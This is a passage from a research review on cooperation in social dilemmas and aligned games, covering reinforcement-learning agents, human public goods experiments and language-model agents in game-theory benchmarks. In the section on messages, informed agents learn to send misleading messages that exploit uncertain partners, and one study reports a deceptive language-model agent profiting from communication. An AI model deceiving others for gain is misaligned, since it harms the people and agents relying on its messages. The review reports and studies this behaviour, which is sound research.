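In a one-shot game, the self-interest level can be calculated from the payoffs. In these environments, agents can cooperate to varying degrees, so the researchers needed another standard for full cooperation. They counted agents as fully cooperative if the agents' total reward was about as high as that of agents trained on a team reward, which splits the total equally among all agents. The self-interest level is then the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep and still reach that total.

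The researchers began training with a single agent and added the others one at a time, letting each agent keep all of its own reward. They then lowered each agent's share of its own reward in nine steps, from 77% to 14% in the seven-agent environments, and continued training the same agents after each step. Every stage lasted 9,000 episodes of 2,000 steps, and they repeated the whole process with five random seeds.

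The agents were selfish at the start by design. If agents that have learned to defect switch to cooperating once they share enough, agents with other starting points would probably learn to cooperate too. This makes it more plausible that cooperating is the best choice whatever the others do, rather than one of several equilibria.

The first stage already produced a dilemma in Commons Harvest. Groups of two to four agents did well in all five runs, but with five to seven agents the harvest collapsed because they ate every apple early on and nothing could grow back. An agent gets the full reward for an apple it eats, but everyone shares the loss from slower regrowth, so the agent's own share of that loss shrinks as the group grows. Adding agents to the pot had the same effect.

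The table shows the average total reward after training at the shares closest to the threshold.

| Share each agent keeps | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 208 | – |
| 33% | 295 | 3,646 |
| 29% | 540 | 4,173 |
| 25% | 510 | 4,613 |
| 22% | 524 | 4,289 |
| 18% | – | 4,313 |

Willis and colleagues chose the largest share whose average was not significantly below the best average. This puts the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. At 0.29, an apple that an agent picks is worth 2.5 times as much to it as one that another agent picks, and at 0.25 it is worth twice as much.

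The estimate for Clean Up depends on the statistical cut-off. At a share of 29%, the total was about 10% below the best, with a p-value of 0.06. The researchers used a cut-off of 0.1. With the more common 0.05, this shortfall would not have counted as significant, and both environments would have the same estimate. The drop in Commons Harvest is much clearer, from 540 to 295, with a p-value of 0.01.

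Recordings of Clean Up showed the change in behavior. Before rewards were shared, three agents in one run cleaned at the start of an episode, left to pick apples as soon as some appeared, and returned to cleaning only when apples stopped growing. After training with shared rewards, one of the three cleaned full-time. It picked no apples but received part of the reward for those the other agents picked.

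To check their estimates, Willis and colleagues trained new groups from single-agent policies without the gradual steps. Agents that kept all their rewards did not learn to cooperate, but agents trained at the self-interest level did, and in both environments they earned more than agents with a team reward. The researchers suggest that a larger personal stake makes credit assignment easier, the same untested explanation that Radke and colleagues gave for their results in Cleanup.

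In this check, agents that kept slightly more than the self-interest level also learned to cooperate, but more slowly. The estimated level is therefore the share at which agents abandon selfish habits they have already learned. Agents without such habits may need to share less.

The estimate's standard for full cooperation is the best result these learners reached, which can fall short of the best possible. In Commons Harvest, even the best groups of seven earned less in total than a single agent on its own. When rewards were almost fully shared, all seven would have gained if one had used the single-agent policy while the other six waited in a corner.

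SocialJax allows a rough comparison, because Guo and colleagues also trained agents at several levels of reward sharing and looked for the least sharing that brought returns within 5% of the best. In Clean Up, this meant each agent kept 25% of its own reward, which matches Willis and colleagues' estimate. In the open version of Harvest, agents needed a fully common reward, so each kept only 14%. The two suites use different maps and training methods, so these levels reflect the particular setup as much as the type of game.

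### The mushrooms that were not a dilemma

Externality Mushrooms looks like a dilemma on paper. With five agents, the immediate rewards are:

| Mushroom | The eater gets | Each other agent gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Green | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Blue | 0 | 0.75 | 3 |

Orange mushrooms, the fourth kind, destroy red ones. An agent earns most from red mushrooms, but the group earns more from green or blue ones, so sharing rewards should help. However, total reward fell slightly as Willis and colleagues lowered the share of their own rewards that agents kept.

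Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. An agent that eats a green one gets a reward of only 0.4 at first, but it gets another 0.4 whenever anyone eats one of the new green mushrooms. So over a whole episode, green is generally the better choice even for a selfish agent.

Agents trained in a group of five from the start didn't learn to eat green mushrooms. They ate almost only red ones and earned little, although each would have gained by switching. The benefit of eating green arrives many steps later and depends on what other agents eat, so a learner struggles to connect it to its own choice. Agents that started alone and gained partners gradually did learn to eat green. A lone agent receives the full reward of 2 for a green mushroom, twice as much as for a red one, and these agents kept eating green as the group grew.

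Willis and colleagues used these two groups, whose agents had all trained only on their own rewards, as the cooperative and defecting policies in a Schelling diagram. Agents generally earned more with the cooperative policy, and welfare was highest when exactly one of the five used the defecting policy. Since a fifth cooperator would lower welfare, the environment does not meet their definition of a dilemma. The red-eating agents' low returns came from a failure of learning rather than a conflict of interest.

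The test covers only these two ways of playing. Neither group specialised in blue mushrooms, which give nothing directly to the eater and a total of 3 to the others. Comparing agents that eat blue with agents that eat green might give a different result.

In SocialJax's version of the environment, sharing did help, raising returns from 232 when agents kept all their rewards to 415 when they kept a third. The regrowth rules may differ, but training could also explain the different result, because these agents did not begin training alone. When agents keep a third of their rewards, the eater immediately gets 0.33 for a red mushroom, 0.4 for a green one and 0.5 for a blue one. Sharing therefore makes the better mushrooms attractive right away, so agents don't have to discover the delayed benefit. The improvement does not prove that the agents' interests conflicted, because reward sharing can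 also raise returns by making a good policy easier to learn.

### Labels and learners

The tests of Harvest disagree about when defecting pays:

| Version | Source of the cooperative policy | When defecting earns more |
|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest (Willis and colleagues) | training with partly shared rewards | always |
| Harvest: Open (SocialJax) | training on a common reward | only if some of the others defect |
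| OpenHarvest (OpenSocialJax) | a prompt to care about the group | always |
| Harvest with unequal agents (Demir and colleagues) | a rule against harmful actions | for both types of agent |

Greed is missing only in SocialJax, where an agent did best by cooperating if everyone else did. The versions also differ in group size and layout, so the labels may not be the only cause. There is a similar disagreement about Coins. The estimate above implies that taking the other agent's coins always benefits an agent. Demir and colleagues found that it does when the other agent cooperates, but SocialJax's diagram shows the opposite in that case. The estimate assumes that both policies collect coins equally well, which may not be true of policies from separate training runs.

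The labels "cooperative" and "defecting" are also relative. In Willis and colleagues' test of Clean Up, the "defecting" agents cleaned the river too, but usually waited until it was dirtier. Leibo and colleagues' definition requires only that some cooperative and some defecting policies meet the inequalities. A positive result therefore holds for the policies tested, and another pair might pass even if the tested pair fails.

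The test also needs agents that can cooperate, and standard training may not produce them. In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) built eight versions of a Stag Hunt on a five-by-five grid. Each of the two agents earns 25 if they reach the stag together and 2 for reaching a plant, but loses 1 for reaching the stag alone. With these rewards, hunting is the better choice if the partner is more than 12% likely to hunt. The versions differ only in whether the agents and the stag start in fixed or random places, and whether the stag approaches the nearest agent or moves at random.

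In five versions, the agents learned to hunt together much of the time. In the other three, all with a randomly moving stag, they almost always settled for plants. Longer training and different settings did not help. The researchers then trained new agents in two stages, first with no reward for plants and a small penalty for every step, and then with the original rewards. These agents learned to hunt in all three versions.

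With policies of both kinds, the researchers could now measure the payoffs. In one of the three versions, the payoffs were about R = 15.3, S = 0.5, T = 2.0 and P = 2.0, which makes it a Stag Hunt. Without the two-stage training, they would have had no cooperative policy to test, and the environment might have looked like one in which hunting isn't worthwhile. Yasir and colleagues also trained a single program that controlled both agents and maximised their combined reward. It did about as badly in the same three versions, even though a single controller has no conflict of interest.

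## Cooperation when agents are unsure whether their interests coincide

A researcher can train extra agents to find out whether an environment is a social dilemma, but the agents in it usually have to act without knowing. In the two-player pot, a selfish agent should keep its coins if the multiplier f is 1.5 and pay them in if f is 3.5. An agent that misjudges f may defect even when cooperating would earn it more.

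### Ten agents and a noisy multiplier

Orzan and colleagues trained pools of ten independent learners with 4 coins each. In every training epoch, they drew two agents and a value of f at random, and the pair played the game 200 times. They trained each pool for 10,000 epochs and averaged the results over 20 runs. The agents saw f before acting but had no memory of earlier rounds.

Some pools used ordinary Q-learning, which keeps a separate table entry for each value of f, so these agents trained on only four values: 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3.5. Others used deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a small neural network, and trained on the whole range from 0.5 to 3.5.

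When the agents knew f exactly, the table learners cooperated at f = 3.5 and defected at 0.5, 1 and 1.5, as theory predicts for selfish agents. The deep learners did the same except at 1.5, where they cooperated 78% of the time even though keeping is the dominant strategy.

Orzan and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Deep Q-learning is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and a network uses the same weights for every f, so what it learns in one game affects its behavior in others. Games in which paying is best for everyone made up half of the training range, while games in which paying wastes coins made up only a sixth, so the networks may have learned to cooperate in the former and carried that behavior into the dilemmas. A table learner avoids this because it keeps separate entries for each f.

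The spillover explanation seems incomplete. A selfish agent should keep its coins when f is below 2 and pay them when f is above 2. Each choice was best in exactly half of the range, and by equally large margins, so a network that only confused games with similar values of f should still switch from keeping to paying near f = 2. The researchers did not test either explanation separately.

They then added Gaussian noise to the multiplier that the deep learners observed, and replaced negative readings with 0. The noise had a standard deviation of 2, which is large given that the multiplier varies by only 3.

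| True f | Cooperation with exact readings | Cooperation with noisy readings | Ideal selfish agent with noisy readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 9% | 23% |
| 1.0 | 2% | 12% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 16% | 40% |
| 3.5 | 98% | 40% | 77% |

### How much of the drop was unavoidable?

The last column does not come from Orzan and colleagues' paper, but it follows from their set-up. Paying in 4 coins changes an agent's return by 2f − 4, whatever the partner does. Since this amount is linear in f, an ideal selfish agent needs to know only the expected value of f given its reading, and should pay if that value is above 2. The possible values of f are spread evenly around 2 and the noise is symmetric, so the expected value is above 2 exactly when the reading is. The probability of such a reading is

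Φ((f − 2)/2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

At f = 3.5, cooperation fell from 98% to 40%. An ideal agent would have cooperated 77% of the time, so about 21 of the 58 percentage points lost were unavoidable and the other 37 were due to a failure of learning.

The drop at f = 1.5 has a different meaning. A selfish agent that knows f would never contribute there, so noise should have raised cooperation from 0% to 40%. Cooperation fell instead because the learners had been cooperating against their own interest before noise was added.

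The noisy learners paid less often than the ideal agent in all four games. Their rates roughly match those of an agent that pays only if its reading is above a threshold between 3.2 and 4. One likely reason is that they had little to gain by learning the right threshold. Across the whole range, always paying and always keeping are equally good for a selfish agent, and the ideal rule earns only about 0.28 coins a round more than either. With exact readings, the best rule earns 0.75 coins a round more.

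The benchmark applies to agents that base each action on a single reading, as these agents did. An agent with a memory could average its readings over a match, or work out f from a single payoff, since an agent that is the only one to pay receives exactly 2f coins.

An agent that maximised welfare would pay regardless of its reading. A payment changes welfare by 4f − 4, so it helps the group on average whenever the expected value of f is above 1. Even after a reading of 0, that expected value is about 1.5.

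### Reputations, norms and imagined partners

Orzan and colleagues tested three remedies. The first gives each agent a good or bad reputation that its partner can see. An agent gets a good reputation if it cooperates with a partner whose reputation is good or defects against one whose reputation is bad. Otherwise, it gets a bad reputation. Reputations change only when the true f is at least 1. They can make cooperation worthwhile in a dilemma. At f = 1.5, cooperating costs an agent 1 coin, but a partner's cooperation gives it 3.

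The second remedy adds steering agents, which do not learn. They pay whenever their reading is at least 1 and their partner has a good reputation. Their readings are as noisy as everyone else's.

The third is an intrinsic reward, which the agent generates by imagining a game against a copy of itself, with f equal to its reading. If both pay, each gets 4 times the reading, and if both keep, each gets 4. Paying is therefore better in the imagined game at any reading above 1, whereas in the real game it is better only above 2. The imagined payoff made up 90% of the agent's reward.

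| True f | No remedy | Reputation | Reputation, half steering agents | Intrinsic reward | Reputation and intrinsic reward | All three, half steering agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 22% | 34% | 31% | 30% | 15% |
| 1.0 | 12% | 25% | 57% | 36% | 37% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 16% | 33% | 64% | 45% | 49% | 71% |
| 3.5 | 40% | 65% | 83% | 78% | 83% | 91% |

Every remedy increased cooperation at f = 3.5, but contributions also rose at f = 0.5, where they waste coins. With nine steering agents out of ten and no intrinsic reward, contributions reached 45% at f = 0.5 and 98% at f = 1. Steering agents with noisy readings can contribute at most half the time at f = 1, so these rates are presumably for the learning agent, which seems to have contributed almost regardless of its reading.

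The waste is small compared with the gains. A payment destroys 2 coins when f = 0.5 and creates 10 when f = 3.5. Reputation alone reduced a pair's earnings by about 0.5 coins a round at f = 0.5 and raised them by about 5 at f = 3.5. The net effect would be worse if f were usually below 1.

The agents with only the intrinsic reward contributed at nearly the same rates as the ideal selfish agent, but only by coincidence. An agent that maximised their modified reward would have contributed about 40%, 50%, 60% and 89% of the time in the four games. They still contributed less often than that, and the shortfall happened to cancel out the increase from the intrinsic reward.

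Combining all three remedies separated the games best, with contribution rates of 15% at f = 0.5 and 91% at f = 3.5. Orzan and colleagues suggest that the imagined games weaken the steering agents' push to contribute in every game. Results varied a lot when nearly all agents were steering agents, and with nine of them the standard deviation at f = 1.5 was 36 percentage points.

Without noise, reputation alone made the tabular learners cooperate reliably at f = 1.5. The intrinsic reward brought their cooperation to only about 51%, and it had no effect on the deep learners.

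### Messages that inform and messages that deceive

Agents with different information could also communicate. *Emergent Cooperation and Deception in Public Good Games* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2023) trained pairs of agents on single rounds at f = 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. In some experiments, agents could send symbols with no fixed meaning before acting. They had to learn what to send and how to respond, and training included extra incentives to send informative messages and react to them.

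Without messages, an agent with noisy readings, paired with a fully informed partner, cooperated 17%, 36%, 61% and 80% of the time in the four games. The ideal rates are 23%, 40%, 60% and 77%, so a learner can come close. However, the researchers divided the rewards in each game by that game's highest possible reward, which reduced the stakes most at high f. An agent that maximised these scaled rewards would cooperate only about half the time at f = 3.5, so the close match may be partly luck.

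In this experiment, noise increased cooperation in the dilemma. At f = 1.5, two fully informed agents cooperated 2% of the time, compared with 36% for the noisy agent. Grossi, Orzan and colleagues conclude in *Learning to Cooperate under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* that uncertainty can raise cooperation in dilemmas but makes it harder where cooperating is the dominant strategy. Whether uncertainty raises or lowers cooperation depends on how often agents cooperate when they know f, which was 78% of the time for the deep learners in the ten-agent pools.

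Attitudes to risk also affect cooperation. The follow-up study, *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities*, gave agents a utility function that could make them avoid or seek risk. Grossi and colleagues report that in experiments with 20 agents, playing four at a time, uncertainty increased cooperation among risk-neutral and risk-seeking agents. In groups with mixed attitudes, more risk-seeking led to more cooperation, but agents also contributed fairly often when f was below 1.

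When the informed agent could send messages, its uncertain partner cooperated at least 95% of the time in every game. The informed agent cooperated only 9% of the time at f = 0.5 and 17% at f = 1.5. The informed agent gains 2f coins when its partner pays, so it benefits from encouraging payment whatever f is.

The uncertain agent would have done better to ignore the messages. The reported rates imply that without messages it earned about 0.5 coins a game more than if it had always kept its coins, and that with messages it earned almost nothing extra. Giving it an explicit statistical model of the possible multipliers made it harder to deceive, and it then paid 47% of the time at f = 0.5, down from 95%.

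Messages increased cooperation when both agents were equally uncertain. With a noise level of 0.5 and the statistical model, cooperation rose from 16% to 65% at f = 1.5 and from 76% to 92% at f = 2.5. It also rose from 0% to 18% at f = 0.5, where the payments were wasted. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2025) report the same contrast in *Learning in public goods games*. They found that messages help equally uncertain agents cooperate, but that better-informed agents use them to exploit others.

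Messages can reduce cooperation even when everyone knows that interests are aligned. With three fully informed players, cooperation at f = 3.5 fell from 95% to 33% when they could communicate, and at f = 5.5 it fell from 100% to 73%. Contributing is dominant at both values, so the agents failed to learn their best action. Having to learn a language at the same time may have made that action harder to learn.

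Language-model agents can also gain from deception. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) placed one deceptive agent among three benevolent ones in a 30-round public goods game, in which agents contributed by cleaning. The deceptive agent's advantage was about three times as large when agents could exchange messages as when they could not. The benevolent agents could not exclude it from the harvest, and no individual agent had to take on the burden of calling it out.

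### People who hold back when contributing pays

People sometimes withhold contributions in aligned games even when they can look up every payoff. Saijo and Nakamura (1995), in *The "Spite" Dilemma in Voluntary Contribution Mechanism Experiments*, found this at the University of Tsukuba. Groups of seven played ten rounds of one public goods game and then ten of another, and each player had 10 tokens per round. In one game, every token invested returned 0.7 tokens to each member of the group (f = 4.9), which makes it a dilemma. In the other, it returned about 1.43 (f = 10), which makes it a Harmony game.

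In *The Spite Dilemma Revisited* (2007), Saijo, Shen and colleagues published the original data and repeated the experiment with 56 students in Shanghai. The table shows average contributions out of 10 tokens.

| Game | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|
| Harmony, played first | 5.8 | 7.4 |
| Harmony, played second | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| Dilemma, played first | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| Dilemma, played second | 2.2 | 3.6 |

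The Japanese players departed further from their most profitable choice in the Harmony game than in the dilemma. Saijo and Nakamura attribute this to spite, meaning that some players cared more about their rank than about their total earnings. If all seven players invested everything, each earned 1,200 points. If one player instead kept everything, that player earned 1,149, only 51 points less, and finished 120 points ahead of the other six, who earned 1,029 each.

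Confusion is another possible explanation, but the evidence is mixed. Players contributed more in the Harmony game if they had already played the dilemma, which suggests that experience helped them. Yet Japanese contributions fell over the course of the Harmony game, from 7.0 to 6.5 when it was played before the dilemma and from 8.1 to 7.3 when it was played after. In China, more than half of the players reported noticing that they could get ahead of others by contributing less, but choosing to maximise their own earnings.

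The Japanese result may also depend on the design. Saijo and colleagues mention a Canadian replication that found no spite. *A Four Country Comparison of Spite, Cooperation and Errors* (Brandts, Saijo and Schram, 2000) tested students in Japan, the Netherlands, Spain and the United States. In groups of four, each student had 9 tokens and chose a contribution for each of ten different private returns. A random draw then decided which choice counted.

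In the main sessions, players held back only about 8% of their tokens when contributing was the most profitable choice, and Japan did not differ significantly from the other countries. In one of the two aligned situations, spite cost players about as little as it had in Tsukuba. Even if all the holding back had happened in that situation, players would have held back about 17% of their tokens there, compared with 25–42% in the original experiment. Seeing several returns side by side may have helped players notice when contributing was profitable.

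Brandts and colleagues also tested whether mistakes alone could explain the results. In some sessions, deviating from the most profitable choice cost players the same amount in the aligned games as in the dilemmas. If players deviated only by mistake, and made costly mistakes less often, they should have deviated about equally in both. Instead, they held back 9% of their tokens in the aligned games and contributed 36% in the dilemmas. Some contributions in the dilemmas therefore probably reflected a wish to cooperate. In the main sessions, players contributed very little when doing so would have wasted tokens.

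Rolf Kümmerli and colleagues proposed a third explanation in a 2010 paper whose abstract appears in Cognition and Culture's *A deflationary approach to economic games*. In a standard public goods game, the selfish choice is to contribute nothing, so every mistake looks like generosity. They therefore changed the game so that contributing everything earned people the most. Contributions rose but did not reach 100%. They concluded that people resist extreme choices. This tendency would make people contribute too much in social dilemmas and too little when interests are aligned.

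A tendency to avoid extremes cannot fully explain these deviations either. It does not predict whether players will deviate more in the aligned game or in the dilemmas. The Japanese players in Tsukuba deviated more in the aligned game, while Brandts and colleagues' players deviated more in the dilemmas. Many people also readily chose extremes. In one Shanghai group, six of the seven players contributed all 10 tokens in every round of the Harmony game.

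Other researchers have tried to distinguish confusion from concern for others in dilemmas. In work by Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West, people who put money into a "black box" without knowing that it benefited other players contributed about as much as people who knew. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation...*, studied why contributions usually fall over time. One theory is that disappointed cooperators retaliate, and another is that confused players learn what earns them more. Most earlier experiments had shown players both their own payoffs and the others' choices, so the results could not distinguish these theories. Burton-Chellew and Guérin separated the two kinds of information in an experiment with 616 Swiss participants and concluded that self-interested learning mattered more.

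Uncertainty about the return may affect people less than it affected the deep learners. In *Does Uncertainty Deter Provision of Public Goods?* (2017), players did not know their own or anyone else's return from the public good. They contributed as much as players with a fixed return, and their contributions declined similarly over time. Unlike the deep learners, they did not have to judge how far to trust a noisy reading.

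## Language-model agents in dilemmas and in aligned games

The learners in earlier sections started untrained and changed their behavior only in response to rewards. A language model has usually finished training on text, human ratings and tasks such as programming before an experimenter describes the game in a prompt. The payoffs are only words in that prompt, so the model never receives them and they don't change its weights.

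Aligned payoffs therefore do not guarantee cooperation. They determine which action would earn an agent the most, but the model may pursue another goal, misread the rules or follow a habit from training. The wording of the prompt also matters. In the public goods game of *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), ten agents can each contribute up to 20 tokens, and each contributed token returns 0.5 to its contributor and 5 to the group as a whole. The prompt also states that everyone is better off when contributions are high than when everyone keeps all their tokens. A model may contribute in response to the payoffs or to this statement.

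### Six games told as stories

The benchmark by Cobben and colleagues, discussed earlier in the dispute over the Stag Hunt, is the largest comparison across types of game. It has 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, which GPT-5.1 wrote from entries in a database of AI risks. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, the defence ministers of two rival states each decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their development. The scenarios describe the outcomes in words, without payoff numbers. Two copies of the same model play the two sides, each choosing once without communicating. The score is the share of scenarios in which the pair reaches an outcome with the highest total payoff.

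The 15 models were Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3.2, two Llama models and two Qwen3 models.

| Game | Scenarios | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 490 | 47% | 2% (Grok 4.1 Fast) | 98% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Battle of the Sexes | 141 | 47% | 23% (GPT-5 Nano) | 68% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
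| Stag Hunt | 317 | 57% | 20% (Grok 4.1 Fast) | 85% (Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3 8B) |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | 36% (Qwen3 8B) | 92% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Coordination | 180 | 80% | 50% (Qwen3 30B) | 92% (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro) |
| No Conflict | 28 | 100% | 96% (two models) | 100% (13 models) |

The models did better in Chicken, which is a dilemma, than in the Stag Hunt, so their scores don't follow the degree of conflict. This is partly because a pair can often reach the highest total in Chicken in two ways, by both cooperating or by one side giving way. In the Battle of the Sexes, the models ended up at the same venue slightly less often than two players flipping coins, who would match half the time. Two copies of the same model fail in this game whenever each chooses the option that favors its own side.

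No Conflict is the closest of the six to the Harmony game, and Cobben and colleagues include it as a sanity check. It has only 28 scenarios, so a model that scores 96% has missed one. The scores suggest that these models rarely fail when the best action is obvious, but the sample is too small to compare them.

An agent that maximised its own payoff would cooperate more in the Stag Hunt than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is dominant. Gemini 3 Flash fits this pattern, with 85% in the Stag Hunt and 18% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Claude Opus 4.5 (70% in the Stag Hunt and 98% in the Prisoner's Dilemma), GPT-5.2 (31% and 59%) and GPT-5 Mini (39% and 66%) show the reverse. These three models reached mutual cooperation less often in the game where it was each player's favourite outcome. The two games use different stories, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the payoffs.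 The models may have chosen the safe action in the Stag Hunt because it looks like the responsible one in a story about danger.

Much of the models' cooperation depends on the story used to present the game. Adding payoff numbers to the story lowered the rate of welfare-maximising outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken by 10.6 percentage points on average. The rate fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and two small models, but hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and two others. When the story was removed and only the payoffs were left, the models defected in about 91% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas.

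*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma presented without a story. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B defected essentially every time. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the nine, mixed its choices. Cooperation rates depend on the prompt as well as the model, so the same model can look altruistic in one study and purely payoff-maximising in another.

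In the Coordination scenarios, the models often picked whichever option came first in the list, a convention that works as long as both players see the options in the same order. With payoff numbers shown, pairs matched 85% of the time, but shuffling the options lowered this by 10.5 points on average. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 3 to 6 points, so they seem to have relied more on the content of the options. Pairing different models also lowered scores across the benchmark, by 6 points on average.

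### The Harmony game as a control

If a model cooperates half the time in a Prisoner's Dilemma, it may be weighing its own gain against the partner's, or it may not understand the game. The Harmony game can separate these explanations, because cooperating is the best action for any agent that cares about its own return, the group's or both.

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in a Prisoner's Dilemma and a Harmony game. Models played 20 rounds against a scripted partner in an "investment game" with two neutrally named projects. The researchers varied the partner's reputation, its facial expressions, and whether it played generously or tried to extort the model, which gave 18 conditions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the payoffs were R = 5, S = 2, T = 7 and P = 3. In the Harmony game they were R =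 8, S = T = 7 and P = 3, so defecting earned a player 1 point less than cooperating against a cooperator and 4 points less against a defector.

| Models | Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperation in the Harmony game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o | 43–57% | about 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 | 52–57% | 100% |

The two generations look alike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and only the Harmony game shows that the older models hardly responded to the change in incentives. The older models had all passed a quiz on the rules, but their explanations suggest that they were trying to match their partner. After a round in which both players had defected, GPT-4o judged it "safer" to defect again, although if its partner also defected again, it would earn 3 points by defecting and 7 by cooperating.

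The newer models, which reason at length before answering, cooperated in every round of every condition. De Melo and colleagues ran each condition only once, but that still gave 360 decisions per model. When they turned the reasoning effort down to its minimum, the only lapse came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which defected in one game after its partner had defected four times in a row, writing that this might serve as leverage. Punishing a defector can make sense in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but in this game it only lowered the model's score.

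Longer reasoning may not explain the difference. The newer models were also trained differently and probably differ in size, and they did almost as well with little reasoning. None of the six open-weight models in the study cooperated fully in the Harmony game, not even Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking and a Qwen 3.5 model, which also reason before they answer. Five of the six have 9 to 35 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models.

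Small models can fail in a stranger way. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of identical models play ten rounds of four games, with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 arranged to fit each game. In half of the games, the agents also exchanged a one-sentence message before each round. The study measured how often an agent switched actions from one round to the next. An agent that chooses at random, with fixed probabilities, switches at most half the time.

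| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma, no messages | With messages | Harmony, no messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85% | 13% | 100% | 9% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 95% | 24% | 93% | 16% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44% | 22% | 13% | 11% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 52% | 36% | 28% | 24% |

Without messages, both Qwen agents alternated between cooperating and defecting throughout the Harmony game in 591 of 600 pairs, even though cooperating is the dominant strategy. Most of these pairs alternated in step, cooperating together in one round and defecting together in the next. Alternating in step earns an average of 2.5 a round, half of what steady cooperation would earn. A researcher who looked only at the average cooperation rate would see 50% and might conclude that the agents had mixed motives. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may avoid repeating their last answer, though they did not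 test this.

Messages cannot change the payoffs, but they reduced switching from 64% to 19% across all games and models. They also raised the rate of mutual cooperation by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game. Part of the effect has little to do with what the partner wrote. When the researchers replayed Qwen's decisions, its partner's real message lowered the expected switching rate by 13 points compared with no message, and unrelated text lowered it by 7. The same unrelated text raised the rate by 8 points when it was labelled as coming from the partner. For Falcon, unrelated text lowered switching about as much as the real message did.

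More capable models may use messages to take advantage of each other. In Cobben and colleagues' Chicken scenarios, allowing non-binding messages raised the share of mutual crashes from 6% to 26%, and contracts raised it to 38%. Models often went straight when they expected the other side to swerve. That is the best response to a swerve, but the models crash if both make the same prediction. Across all six games, a trusted mediator that privately recommended an action to each player helped most, raising the rate of welfare-maximising outcomes by 31 percentage points. A mediator can assign different roles to identical players, while exchanging similar promises doesn't.

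### Contributing when nobody benefits

In some aligned games, such as the pot with a multiplier below 1, keeping one's money is best for both the individual and the group. These games can show whether a model that contributes is responding to incentives or contributing by default.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested this with a game based on climate negotiations. Six players start with 40 units each and can pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p. Players who split the target equally pay 20 each and keep 20. If nobody pays anything, each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average.

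| Probability of catastrophe | Everyone pays a fair share | Nobody pays | Best for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 | pay nothing |
| 0.1 | 20 | 36 | pay nothing |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | either |
| 0.9 | 20 | 4 | pay a fair share |

Below p = 0.5, the only equilibrium is for everyone to pay nothing, which is also best for the group. Above it, paying nothing and paying a fair share are both equilibria, so the players face a coordination problem.

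The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, each playing with copies of itself. Four of the five paid roughly a fair share at every risk above zero. Four also paid when the risk was zero, where each unit paid was lost. At p = 0.9, paying a fair share looks like successful coordination, but at p = 0.1 it leaves each player 16 units worse off in expectation. People in the public goods experiments described earlier did better in this respect, because most contributed very little when contributing would waste tokens.

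The original prompt called the pool a "climate account" and said that the group must reach the target. Replacing this with neutral wording made little difference. Telling each agent that only its own final cash payoff mattered made most models pay less when the risk was zero. But only GPT-5.6 Luna then followed the incentives, paying little when the risk was low and a fair share when it was high.

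In separate questions, several models correctly identified which strategy earned more on average at each risk, yet they went on contributing the same amounts, so ignorance doesn't seem to be the main reason for their choices. The models also failed to adapt to their partners. When five scripted players contributed so little that the target was out of reach, or so much that it was certain to be met, no model adopted the best response of contributing nothing. Two models kept contributing even after the outcome was settled.

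Huynh and colleagues conclude that good results in self-play are not evidence that a model can adapt. High contributions in an ordinary public goods game are similarly inconclusive, because a model may contribute out of concern for the group or by default. These explanations can be distinguished only when contributing does no good.

### Help that costs the helper nothing

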